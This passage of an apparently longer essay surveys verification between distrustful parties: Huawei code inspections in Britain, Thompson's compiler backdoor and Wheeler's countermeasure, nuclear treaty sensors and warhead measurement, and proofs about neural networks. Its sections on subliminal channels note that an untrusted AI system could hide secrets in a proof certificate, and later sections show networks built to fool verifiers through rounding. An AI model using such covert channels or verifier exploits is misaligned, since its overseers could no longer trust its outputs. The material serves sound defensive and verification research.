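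The centre first tried it in 2011 and failed. Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the code for the features British operators had bought. Huawei promised the complete code in December 2016 and delivered it during 2017. Every new package contained more code than the one it replaced, so the centre had been reading incomplete source for about six years. The board did not call this deception in its reports, but a company with something to hide could have withheld code in the same way.

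In *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017), the HCSEC Oversight Board concluded that the centre had met its obligation to provide assurance that the risks were "sufficiently mitigated". The next year the board offered "only limited assurance" in its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018), partly because nobody could trace the executables in British networks back to the source code in Banbury. In a trial of four products, the centre and Huawei had got only one to build repeatably.

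That one success turned out to be no use. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019*, no British operator could install the repeatable version, because it depended on particular versions of other components that their networks couldn't accommodate. The report also explains why the other builds were so hard to reproduce:

- The virtual machines that built the software still contained source code and other leftovers from earlier builds.
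- Some compilers could produce different output from the same source, or optimised it differently depending on the machine's settings.
- Components with the same version number sometimes differed significantly.

The centre had reported many of these problems in 2016, and Huawei had rejected its findings. The problems look like disorder rather than concealment, but disorder also makes concealment easier, because a company with a messy build process can blame the mess for any mismatch.

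By the end of 2019 the centre had verified eight builds, but the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* still calls binary equivalence "a bespoke project", work Huawei did specially for Britain rather than as a routine part of releasing software. Each match covered only one version. Britain's four operators were using five versions of the same 5G base station, and the centre had to analyse each one separately.

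### What the inspectors found

Reading the code was still worthwhile. In 2018 the centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators. The software for one 4G base station contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four versions, and 304 partial copies. A later release had 6 complete and 17 partial copies, but still appeared vulnerable to ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006.

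Source code can mislead a reviewer even when it matches the program that runs. C programs often copy data with the function memcpy, which doesn't check whether the data will fit. Huawei's coding rules required safer versions that do check. The centre examined the binary on a circuit board that handled traffic from untrusted networks, and found more than 5,000 direct calls to safe copying functions and more than 600 to unsafe ones. In the source, it found lines that redefined a "safe" function as plain memcpy, so a reviewer who saw only the call would have thought the program was checking the size. The HCSEC Oversight Board suspected that some developers were hiding bad practice instead of fixing it.

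The NCSC did not believe that the Chinese state had caused the defects. Huawei (2019) went further, claiming that the board's report confirmed that its equipment had no backdoors (hidden ways in). The report could not have confirmed that, because it also said that nobody could be confident that the binaries in use were built from the source code in Banbury.

Matching the eight builds did not raise the board's assurance either. Its 2020 report again offered only limited assurance, mainly because Huawei's engineering was still poor. A perfect match would have shown that the centre had read the right program, but that program could still have been badly engineered.

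### American sanctions and the July 2020 decision

On 28 January 2020, the British government decided that operators could keep using Huawei's equipment under restrictions, even though two reports in a row from the board had offered only limited assurance. One of the restrictions was that HCSEC's work had to continue. The United States had already put Huawei on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, in May 2019, but the NCSC still thought it could mitigate the risk from the equipment that connects customers to the network.

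On 15 May 2020 the United States tightened its rules again, restricting Huawei's ability to use American technology and software to make chips abroad, according to the NCSC (2020). On 14 July the British government banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and gave operators until the end of 2027 to remove what they already had (UK Government, *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027*). The law firm Baker McKenzie reports that the National Security Council made the decision after new advice from the NCSC about the American sanctions.

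The NCSC expected the sanctions to disrupt Huawei's supplies within 3 to 12 months. But according to the advice quoted in *The NCSC advice over Huawei is convoluted but ultimately makes sense*, supply problems did not directly affect Britain's strategy for managing the risk. The NCSC was more worried that Huawei would have to redesign its products around different components. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* says the NCSC feared that it and the centre could no longer provide enough assurance for some products.

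The sanctions therefore seem to have triggered the decision, since the NCSC knew about Huawei's poor engineering in January and had accepted the risk. The board says it had no input into that year's policy decisions, but its findings probably still mattered indirectly. Even limited assurance depended on the centre's close knowledge of defects in the existing equipment, and much of that knowledge would have been useless for redesigned products. The published advice doesn't show how much weight ministers gave to pressure from Washington or from their own MPs.

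### A backdoor that isn't in the source

Suppose Huawei had sent all its source code from the start, and every build had matched. The binaries could still have contained a backdoor that was nowhere in the source. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained how in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. The attacker works on the compiler:

1. They change the compiler's source so that, whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret password that always works.
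2. They add a second change, so that whenever the compiler compiles its own source, it puts both changes into the new compiler.
3. They compile this source once, install the result, and delete both changes from the source.

The source code of both the password program and the compiler is now clean. But anyone who builds a new compiler from the clean source has to use the old compiler, which puts the changes back. Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects people who run untrusted code.

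Binary equivalence would not expose this attack if the inspector used the company's own tools. Huawei had promised to give the centre its build environments along with its code. If those environments had contained a corrupted compiler, it would have added the same backdoor in Banbury as in China, and the two binaries would have matched. The board's reports don't suggest that Huawei did this, but simpler attacks of this kind do happen. In 2015 many Chinese app developers unknowingly used altered copies of Apple's programming tools, known as XcodeGhost, which put malicious code into their apps.

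### Diverse double-compiling

David A. Wheeler developed a test for Thompson's attack in a 2005 paper and a 2009 dissertation. The test needs a second compiler, T, with a different origin from the suspect compiler, A. The tester first confirms that A compiles its own published source, *s*, into an exact copy of itself, and then compiles *s* twice more.

| Step | If A matches its source | If A hides Thompson's backdoor |
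|---|---|---|
| A compiles *s* | The result is A | The result is A, because the backdoor copies itself |
| T compiles *s*, producing X | X does what *s* describes | X does what *s* describes, with no backdoor |
| X compiles *s*, producing Y | Y is identical to A | Y has no backdoor, so it differs from A |

X and A will contain different machine code even if neither has been tampered with, because T and A translate source in different ways, so the tester compiles twice. If A has not been tampered with, X and A are both translations of *s*, so they should behave the same way and produce the same file from the same source. The tester can then compare Y with A byte by byte.

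The test assumes that T does not insert the same backdoor when it compiles *s*. T can be slow, and it can have other backdoors as long as they don't affect this result. A government could write T itself or use a compiler made before A existed. It could also repeat the test with several compilers, so that an attacker would need to have corrupted all of them in compatible ways. As with proof checkers, the compilers have to be independent, because A may have infected T if somebody used A to build it.

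Wheeler applied the test to GCC, one of the most widely used compilers, with Intel's compiler as T, and the final files matched. The test also exposed a deliberate backdoor in a Lisp compiler. It can give false alarms. In Wheeler's earlier trial on a small C compiler, the files didn't match at first, and he traced the difference to harmless bugs.

A match shows only that A corresponds to *s*. Someone still has to read *s*, because a backdoor written openly in the source would not prevent a match.

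### Reproducible builds and verified compilers

Wheeler's test works only if a compiler always gives the same output for the same input. Many software projects now aim for this property, called reproducible builds, in everything they release. They remove the build date from the output, sort files into a fixed order and record the exact version of every tool. Anyone can then rebuild the program and compare its short cryptographic fingerprint with that of the official version. The great majority of packages in Debian, a Linux distribution, are already reproducible, but Huawei's builds were far from reproducible.

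Even without reproducible builds, operators could have installed binaries that the centre had built, so nobody would have had to match Huawei's binaries to the inspected source. That might have worked between a customer and a supplier. But a rival state would be unlikely to run a program compiled by its inspector on its most sensitive computers, because it would fear a backdoor. With reproducible builds, each government can compile the source with its own tools, so neither has to run the other's binary.

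A verified compiler comes with a machine-checked proof that it translates correctly. The best known is CompCert, a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues verified in Coq. Its main theorem is, in essence:

for every program *S* whose behaviour the C language defines, if compile(*S*) = *P*, then *P* does only what *S* allows.

In 2011 researchers at the University of Utah tested CompCert and ten other compilers with millions of random programs. They found more than 325 bugs in all, but after about six years of processor time they had found no case where CompCert's verified parts produced wrong code.

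CompCert's theorem covers the compiler as written in Coq, so it does not rule out Thompson's attack. The program people run has been through the ordinary OCaml compiler, which could have inserted a backdoor. CakeML, a verified compiler for a language in the ML family, avoids this problem. Its developers had the proof assistant HOL4 run the compiler on its own source as a series of proof steps. This produced machine code that no ordinary compiler has translated, along with a theorem about that code. Users must still trust HOL4 and the processor, among other things.

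### A checker at home and a system abroad

An inspecting state can use all these methods for its own proof checker. Since the checker outputs only yes or no, the inspector can compile it with two unrelated compilers and compare the outputs, without needing identical binaries. Candle, the verified checker that Ramana Kumar helped to write, runs on CakeML, and its proof covers the machine code. Thompson's attack would also be hard to use against a private checker, because the corrupted compiler has to recognise the program it alters, and the compiler's makers would never have seen the checker. The inspector still has to obtain processors, but the machine condition looks manageable for checking proofs.

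The inspector can't do any of this for the rival's system, because the host chooses the compiler, the computers and what to load on them. Even if the host extended its proof down to the machine code, as the seL4 team did, the inspector would still not know whether the host's computers run that code. Some AI proposals would have the chips report what they are running, but the inspector would then need to know whether the chips can be trusted.

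Britain was in a much better position than such an inspector. The equipment was in British networks, British companies decided what to install on it, and Huawei wanted their business enough to open its source code. Even so, matching eight builds took from 2011 to 2019. When the NCSC lost confidence, the government could at least order British companies to remove the equipment. It could not have done that with a data centre in China.

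## Nuclear warhead inspections: measurements from devices neither side trusts

In the 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union considered burying seismometers, which record tremors, on each other's land to detect secret underground explosions under a proposed treaty banning nuclear tests. The inspector had to be sure that the host could not fake the readings, and the host had to be sure that the instruments transmitted nothing else.

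Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, worked on this problem for nearly two decades. Other researchers faced a harder version when they tried to build a machine that could examine a nuclear warhead without revealing its design.

### Readings that the host can see but not fake

Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Nuclear Command and Control* describes a design in which engineers would fit seismometers into a steel tube, lower it into a drill hole and fill the hole with concrete. The seismometers would pick up any attempt to dig out the tube. False readings were a bigger worry than tampering with the buried instrument, because the host could intercept the data before it left the country and send a recording of quiet ground instead.

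Encryption would prevent that, but the Soviet Union would have objected because it could not tell whether an encrypted message contained a record of a tremor or a spy's report (Adleman and Rivest, *The Use of Public Key Cryptography in Communication System Design*, 1978). Under one early proposal, the United States would hand over each month's key at the end of the month so that the Soviets could read that month's messages. A month was apparently too long to wait, and more frequent handovers made the keys too hard to manage safely.

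The solution came from public-key cryptography, then two years old. It uses a pair of keys, one to encrypt and the other to decrypt, and in the version needed here nobody can practically work out either key from the other. The inspector seals the encryption key inside the sensor and gives the decryption key to the host. Each reading then goes through three steps:

1. The sensor adds an agreed ending to the reading and encrypts the whole message.
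2. The host decrypts it, confirms that it contains only a plausible reading and the agreed ending, and forwards the encrypted version.
3. The inspector decrypts it and accepts the reading if the ending is there.

Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, calls this authentication without secrecy. In his example, a 48-bit reading is followed by an agreed ending of 16 zeros. The host can't encrypt a forged message, so it has to send 64 random bits and hope they decrypt to something ending in 16 zeros. The chance is 1 in 65,536, and a longer ending makes it smaller.

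The designers also planned for bad faith. A government could disown an embarrassing message by claiming that the official in charge of the keys had defected and forged it, so the sensor would generate its own keys after both sides had sealed it. To check for hidden functions, one side would build several sensors and the other would dismantle a sample.

By 1988 Simmons thought the problem was solved. *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* describes a scheme that links two or more authentication channels, so that each party has to trust only the part it contributed. Nobody can forge a message undetected unless all the parties collude. But the paper assumes that the sensors produce genuine data, and considers only what could happen to the data afterwards.

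### The subliminal channel

Simmons also found a way for the inspector to cheat. The host believes each reading has only one valid encrypted form, but the inspector has secretly given the sensor two encryption keys, which produce different messages that decrypt to the same reading. The sensor uses the first key to send a hidden 0 and the second to send a hidden 1. The host decrypts the message, finds the reading it expected, and forwards it. The inspector decrypts it too, then encrypts the reading with both keys to see which one the sensor used.

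Simmons called this a subliminal channel. Here the hidden bit makes forgery easier, because twice as many encrypted messages are now valid and a random forgery succeeds 1 time in 32,768. Some digital signatures can carry hidden messages without making forgery easier. In Taher ElGamal's scheme, for example, the signer chooses a new random number for each signature, and anyone who knows the signing key can recover that number. The signer can therefore replace the random number with a hidden message. Simmons showed that the hidden message could be as long as the open one.

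*The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) traces the discovery of these channels to an American plan of 1978. The United States would move 100 Minuteman missiles at random among 1,000 silos, so that a Soviet first strike would have to destroy all 1,000. A Soviet sensor in each silo would send a signed message through an American facility, indicating only whether the silo held a missile. The Soviets could then count the missiles without locating them.

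Ten hidden bits would have ruined the plan, because they are enough to identify one of 1,024 silos. According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, a sensor that used a modern randomised signature could hide them by trying random numbers until ten chosen bits of the signature matched the silo's number, which takes about 1,024 attempts on average. ScienceBlogs' *Revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) reports that the National Security Agency thought Simmons's method worked in theory but would have been easy to prevent in practice. One remedy is a signature scheme without random numbers, such as basic RSA, which leaves the signer nothing to choose. The United States never adopted the plan.

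A certificate sent across a border can hide far more information than a signature can, because any theorem has countless valid proofs. Twenty lemmas that don't depend on one another can appear in any order, and the choice of order can encode 61 bits. At one hidden bit per line, a proof as long as the 17-million-line one for the Riemann hypothesis could hide two megabytes, as much text as a few books. The inspector's checker would still accept the proof, because the hidden message doesn't affect its validity.

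Information hidden in a proof certificate is mainly a danger to the host. A spy among the host's engineers, or an untrusted AI system that wrote the proof, could hide design secrets in the certificate, and the host's own government would then deliver them with the file.

The host can remove some hidden messages from a proof by renaming and reordering its lemmas, without invalidating the proof. It can't do the same with a signature, because changing a single bit makes the signature fail. Renaming and reordering destroys only the messages that depend on names and order, so a cautious host might also have a second program, which had never seen the secrets, write a new proof from the statement alone.

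### Two demands on one device

American and Russian treaties have limited missiles and bombers more than warheads. Under the START treaty, American crews removed the wings of B-52 bombers and kept the remains in the open in Arizona so that Russia could see that the aircraft would not fly again. A treaty on dismantling warheads would also need a way to confirm that the object in the container was a real warhead, because otherwise the host could dismantle a dummy and keep the weapon.

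All nuclear weapons contain radioactive material, so a radiation detector can help to identify them. But a detailed measurement would also reveal how much plutonium or uranium the weapon contains and how it is arranged, which nuclear states keep secret. Since the early 1990s, researchers have therefore worked on information barriers, devices that measure the object but display only a pass or a fail. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, describe the two demands on such a device:

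- *Certification.* The host must be confident that the device leaks no secrets, even if it breaks down.
- *Authentication.* The inspector must be confident that the result comes from a true measurement, and that no hidden switch lets the host change it.

Each demand makes the other harder to meet. An inspector who doubts a result will want to take the device apart, but the host will want to keep it because it may have stored secret information about the warhead it measured. If the inspector examines the device beforehand and then leaves it with the host, the host can tamper with it before the measurement. In Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019), Alexander Glaser says that a host that controls the weapon, the machine and the surroundings "can design a machine that always gives you a green light".

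The devices work in one of two ways. Some test for agreed attributes, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. The parties must negotiate the thresholds in advance, and a lump of plutonium that was never part of a weapon might pass. Others compare the object with a template, a measurement of a warhead that the inspector believes to be real, perhaps because they picked it at random from a deployed missile. Template devices can use simpler detectors and finish in minutes instead of hours, but someone has to store the template, which is secret.

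### The Trilateral Initiative and the UK–Norway Initiative

In the Trilateral Initiative (1996–2002), the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on ways for the agency to verify material that the two countries had removed from their weapons programmes. American researchers built a device for the initiative that tested six attributes, including the presence of plutonium. Four computers collected the data, and a fifth combined the results.

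In August 2000, American scientists demonstrated the device to a Russian delegation at Los Alamos, with a real weapon component inside. The visitors saw only the indicator lights. The demonstration showed that a device could measure a secret object in front of foreigners without revealing it, but not that they had any reason to trust the lights. In an account reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, Glaser recalls that Russian inspectors who saw a green light on a visit in the early 2000s were not convinced, and that one of them said the test proved only that the Americans had a green LED and a battery.

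The inspectors' doubts were reasonable. The computers in the American device ran versions of DOS and Windows on Intel processors, and its successor used Windows XP. Nobody could have searched all of that software and hardware for a hidden switch. The initiative ended in 2002 with a draft model agreement, and neither country placed any material under it.

Britain and Norway began a similar project in 2007, the first between a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them. They designed the device jointly from commercially available parts, so that each side knew what every part was for. They also published its software and circuit diagrams. Their first device detected cobalt-60, a radioactive metal that stood in for the material in a weapon. The second measured the ratio of two kinds of plutonium.

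They also relied on random selection. The host provides several supposedly identical copies of the device, and the inspector chooses at random which one will measure the warhead and which ones to take home and dismantle. The copy that measured the warhead stays with the host. Suppose there are ten copies and the inspector dismantles nine. If the host has rigged one copy, it escapes detection only if the inspector picks it to measure the warhead, a chance of 1 in 10. If the host has rigged more than one, the inspector will take at least one of them home. But this assumes that the inspector can recognise a rigged copy, and a small change inside a modern chip could be very hard to find.

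In a 2009 exercise in Norway, Britain and Norway swapped roles. Norwegians played the nuclear state, British specialists played the inspectors, and a cobalt-60 source stood in for the weapon. Both teams practised following an object through a mock dismantlement without seeing inside its container. But because cobalt-60 is not secret, the exercise could not show whether a nuclear state's security officials would allow such a measuring device near a real warhead.

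### A computer from the early 1980s

Kütt and Glaser reviewed these projects and found that few had achieved simplicity, although it was praised in nearly all of them. Their own device runs on an Apple IIe, a home computer whose 6502 processor dates from the 1970s and has 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a modern one.

They give two reasons for trusting such an old chip. Its makers could hardly have rigged it to defeat a warhead detector that nobody had yet designed, and it is simple enough for outsiders to understand completely. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip, reconstructed its whole circuit from the photographs and built a working copy from individual transistors. The chip's limited computing power also leaves little room for hidden software. The measurement program takes up about 4,000 bytes.

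The device records 262,144 gamma rays, which takes two to three minutes, and sorts them by energy into 12 groups. It then computes a score by adding up (*M* − *T*)²/*T* over the groups, where *M* is the measured count in a group and *T* is the template's count. A high score means a poor match. For example, if there were only three groups and the template was 100, 400 and 500, an object that gave 110, 390 and 500 would score 1.25, while one that gave 160, 380 and 460 would score 40.2.

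Kütt and Glaser tested the device on a cobalt-60 source 150 times, and another 150 times after adding a weak caesium-137 source. The scores for the two cases were clearly different. This is good evidence that the old computer can make such measurements, though nobody has yet tried it on a warhead.

The argument from age doesn't cover the whole device. Kütt and Glaser had to build two new circuit boards, one to power the detector and one to turn its pulses into numbers, and a host could hide a switch on either one. Manufacturers also still make the 6502, so a host could substitute a doctored new chip for an old one. Kütt and Glaser suggest comparing chips with the known design under an X-ray microscope, or confirming their age.

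An inspector might be able to run a proof checker on such a machine, but only for small proofs. Kütt and Glaser estimate that modern electronics are thousands or even millions of times more capable than it is. If checking slowed by the same factor, the Riemann hypothesis proof that took nanoda 28 minutes would take between three weeks and half a century, even if it fit in the machine's memory.

### Detectors loaded with the answer

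In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a device that never records the warhead's secret design. It fires neutrons through the inspected object at a set of detectors behind it. Before the measurement, and out of the inspector's sight, the host loads each detector with counts so that a real warhead would bring its total to an agreed number. The table shows how this works for three detectors and an agreed total of 1,000, using invented counts.

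| Detector | Loaded in advance | Added by a real warhead | Total | Added by a dummy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 300 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 350 | 650 | 1,000 | 800 | 1,150 |
| 3 | 580 | 420 | 1,000 | 420 | 1,000 |

With a real warhead, the inspector sees 1,000 everywhere and learns nothing about the numbers in the second and third columns. The dummy lacks some of the metal in front of the second detector, so more neutrons get through and the total there exceeds 1,000.

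The host could try to hide this by loading only 200 counts into the second detector. The host must therefore prepare two supposedly identical sets of detectors and bring out a reference warhead that the inspector accepts as real. The inspector decides at random which set goes behind the reference and which behind the object under test. If a doctored set is behind the reference, its second detector shows 850 and exposes the host. This always happens if the host has doctored both sets. Doctoring only one works half the time, so the host has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting through ten rounds with new detectors each time.

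Random variation could still reveal the secret. Neutrons arrive irregularly, and a count that averages 1,000 typically varies by about 32, the square root of 1,000. If the host loaded exactly 700 counts into the first detector every time, only the warhead's 300 would vary, and the total would vary by only about 17. An inspector who saw enough totals could square that variation to estimate the warhead's count. The loaded counts must therefore vary too, which they do if the host produces them with neutrons. The total then varies by about 32 regardless of how many counts come from the warhead.

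This is a physical version of a zero-knowledge proof, a protocol that convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Cryptographers first devised such protocols for mathematical statements, and some now apply to software. A major advantage for warhead inspections is that the totals aren't secret, so the inspector can read the detectors with their own equipment. The detectors can also work without electronics. They can be tubes of gel containing tiny droplets, some of which turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them.

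The protocol protects the host's secrets only if the host is honest and careful. If the object differs from the reference, the totals show where, so a host that mounted a real warhead slightly out of alignment could reveal part of its design. Both sides must also guard the loaded detectors until the measurement, since anyone who counted the bubbles early would learn the secret.

The 2014 proposal relied on computer simulations. In 2016 Sébastien Philippe and colleagues, including Glaser and Goldston, carried out the experiment with bubble detectors and arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes. Their method showed whether two arrangements matched without revealing what either one looked like. The experiment confirmed the physics but didn't test whether a nuclear state would accept the procedure.

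### Why no treaty uses these methods

No treaty has yet used an information barrier or a zero-knowledge measurement to confirm that an object is a warhead. Treaties have used simpler tests, such as the one in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. Its inspectors could use neutron detectors to confirm that an object the host called non-nuclear was not a warhead. The host could accept this because a detector that finds no neutrons reveals no weapon design.

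Kütt and Glaser blame the lack of trust in the electronics. That is probably only part of the explanation. No treaty has required the United States and Russia to dismantle warheads under inspection, so neither government has had to decide whether a device was good enough. New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor. The two governments are unlikely to let each other measure warheads soon, since they no longer allow inspectors to count missiles.

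Simmons's part of the problem, authenticating the data, has gone better. A Sandia paper, *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, recommended public-key authentication at all critical stations in the treaty's monitoring network, and *Data Authentication Demonstration for Radionuclide Stations* reported a successful trial at stations that detect radioactive particles. The network operates today, although the treaty has never taken effect and, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), is not on track to do so. Signed data were easier to accept because tremors aren't secret, so both sides can read everything a station sends.

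### What a measurement lacks and a proof has

Unlike an information barrier, which has to satisfy two hostile governments, a proof checker has to satisfy only the inspector. Once the host has decided that the proof reveals no secrets, it has no reason to care which program the inspector uses or what happens to the computer afterwards.

The inspector can also copy a proof, take it home and check it again years later, as people did with Lean proofs after the bugs of 2026, but can't repeat a warhead measurement there. If someone finds a hidden switch in the device five years after the inspection, the host may already have dismantled the warhead, and a printed record of the green light would be worthless as evidence.

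Pollack's objection to records of probabilistic tests also applies to a zero-knowledge measurement. A third country that wasn't present can't rule out that the host and the inspector agreed beforehand where each set of detectors would go, whereas a machine-checked proof is equally good evidence for everyone who checks it.

Sensors also need a secret key, and the host has years to extract it. Pierson and Robertson (2015), in *Authentication Without Secrets*, call such systems brittle because anyone who obtains the key can forge every later message. They argue that it is much easier to protect public information from alteration than to keep a secret, since people can compare many copies. A published proof can be protected in this way.

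But unlike a warhead measurement, which is taken from the object itself, a proof is about a written description. To meet the identity condition, a device inside the host's data centre would have to report which program was running there, and it would have to satisfy both demands on an information barrier. Completeness would still not be established, because even a perfect device examines only what the host presents, just as a warhead detector cannot find a warhead in an undeclared bunker.

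## Certificates for neural networks: what has been proved so far

A neural network is a long list of numbers, called parameters, which a training process adjusts until the network does well on examples. Programmers can usually explain why each part of a program is there, but a neural network comes with no such explanation. Running a network is only arithmetic, though, so people can prove theorems about it. The best-known theorems concern a set of small networks that advise drones how to avoid collisions.

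### ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, a worrying size for certified aircraft hardware, so they explored replacing the table with 45 neural networks that need less than 3 megabytes in total. Each network takes five numbers as input: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five possible pieces of advice, which are "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

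Engineers had tested an earlier version of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network could still go wrong somewhere between the tested points. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, set out to exclude that with theorems of this form:

for every input *x* in the region *R*, the output *f*(*x*) meets the condition *C*.

In one theorem, *R* contains situations in which the other aircraft is directly ahead, and *C* is that the network does not advise "clear of conflict". Katz and colleagues proved it for 42 networks, in about 11 minutes each. A theorem about distant, slow aircraft was much harder to prove. It took more than four and a half days of computing for 41 networks, and the program ran out of time on the other four.

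The program found counterexamples in 35 networks to one property, which required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the other aircraft is far away and slow. The networks had a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice, and the team later accepted this behaviour. So the specification was wrong, even though the people who wrote it knew the system well and had no reason to cheat. If a host gave the same explanation for 35 counterexamples, its rival would probably suspect an excuse.

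### Two neurons

Most of these networks are built from ReLUs, units that leave a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. A tiny network, close to one that Katz and colleagues use as an example, has an input *x* and two ReLUs:

*a* = ReLU(*x*), *b* = ReLU(−*x*), *y* = *a* + *b*.

Suppose the claim is that *y* stays below 1.5 whenever *x* is between −1 and 1. The claim is true because *y* is the absolute value of *x*. The simplest way to prove such claims is to pass ranges through the network instead of single numbers. The first row of the table shows the result.

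| Case | *x* | *a* | *b* | *y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at once | −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |
| *x* is at least 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| *x* is at most 0 | −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

The upper bound of 2 is correct but too loose to prove the claim. To reach it, *a* and *b* would both have to be 1, so *x* would have to be 1 and −1 at the same time. The method does not account for the fact that *a* and *b* depend on the same input. Splitting the problem into two cases fixes one of the ReLUs at zero in each, which lowers the bound to 1.

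A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2^300 cases. Katz and colleagues often had to split on only about a tenth of the ReLUs before the bounds settled the rest, but proving the theorem about distant aircraft still took 1.5 million splits. The problem is NP-complete, and no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

Newer tools do much better in practice. They use sloping bounds, which track how each neuron depends on the input, and they work through many cases at once on graphics processors. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools settled all 186 standard ACAS Xu queries within the limit of 116 seconds each. One of them, PyRAT, needed less than three seconds for each of the first 45 queries, which appear to make up the theorem about distant aircraft.

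### From a verdict to a certificate

When a verifier (a tool that tries to prove such theorems) finds a counterexample, anyone can check the counterexample by running the network on it, but checking a verdict of "safe" requires a proof. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) had the verifier Marabou produce such proofs.

The proof is a tree. Each fork is a split into two cases, and each leaf shows that a violation is impossible in that case. For the two-neuron network, the tree has one fork and two leaves. In the case where *x* is at least 0, a violation would have to satisfy three inequalities:

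- *x* ≤ 1, from the input region
- *y* − *x* ≤ 0, because *y* equals *x* in this case
- −*y* ≤ −1.5, because the claim fails

Adding them gives 0 ≤ −0.5, which is false, so there is no violation. The other leaf works in the same way. In a larger network the inequalities need different weights before they cancel, and the proof supplies these weights. For inequalities *Ax* ≤ *b* and weights λ, *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) lists three conditions that a checker must confirm: no weight is negative, λᵀ*A* = 0, and λᵀ*b* < 0. Checking these takes only multiplication and addition.

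Marabou has produced certificates for 113 of 180 ACAS Xu queries, and *Marabou 2.0* (2024) describes the overhead as mild. Many of the other 67 queries probably have counterexamples, so they have no proof of safety. The certificates contain 1.46 million leaves in total, an average of about 13,000 per certificate, for networks with 13,000 parameters.

The trusted base was still larger than an inspector would like. Marabou simplifies each problem before it starts recording the proof, and the certificate in the 2022 version did not cover that step. The checker was part of Marabou itself. It also failed to confirm a few leaves (fewer than one in 10,000), which the team passed to an SMT solver, the kind of large program that certificates are supposed to remove from the trusted base.

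A separate checker, written in the programming language Imandra, removes some of these worries. It uses exact fractions instead of rounded numbers, and Imandra's built-in prover can verify the checker's own code. When *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) appeared, the developers had verified only some of the underlying linear algebra. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents a proof for the step that tests the weights at each leaf, but not for the entire checker. *TorchLean* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in Lean, where a small checker tests bounds that outside verifiers have computed.

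Proof size is also a problem. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, point out that a proof grows with the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons. The best method in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) removes 37% to 82% of a proof on average, but proofs can still grow exponentially.

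An inspector would also need the network's parameters to check a certificate of this kind, because the inequalities contain them. A host would probably guard those parameters as closely as its code.

### Networks that exploit rounding

The theorems so far are about exact numbers, but computers round the results of their arithmetic. With 64-bit floating-point numbers, a computer gives 0 for (10^16 + 1) − 10^16, because it can't store 10^16 + 1 exactly and rounds it down to 10^16. If it does the subtraction first, it gets (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 = 1. A network adds up thousands of products, so its output can depend on the order in which a chip adds them.

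Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their program rounded its numbers and that their safeguards did not guarantee soundness. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding errors can make a verifier's results wrong. They searched efficiently for counterexamples to one verifier's claims about a trained network, and they constructed networks that made another verifier give wrong results.

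An honest developer would seldom run into such cases, but a host could build them on purpose. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, designed networks that detect the order and precision of the arithmetic they run on and behave differently as a result. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. A host could therefore give an inspector the true parameters and a valid proof, and the network could still misbehave on the host's chips. Checking the proof with exact fractions would not help, since the proof is about a network that never rounds.

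The remedy is to prove a theorem that allows for rounding, which PyRAT's developers say their tool does on ordinary processors. Szász and colleagues argue that covering everything a deployed network might do is much harder, partly because the order of operations can vary from run to run. Two governments would have to specify at least the chip and the software used to run the network.

Rounding also caused trouble in the verification competition. Earlier editions accepted a counterexample if it came within a small tolerance of breaking the property, so one tool could prove a property and another refute it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers tightened the rule, but they concede that some borderline cases will always depend on the software that runs the network.

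### The 2026 competition

Thirteen tools took part in 2026. α,β-CROWN won, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track. The table gives its results on five sets of networks.

| Networks | Parameters | Queries settled | Time limit per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 | 20 seconds |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 | 116 seconds |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 | 100 seconds |
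| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 | 100 seconds |
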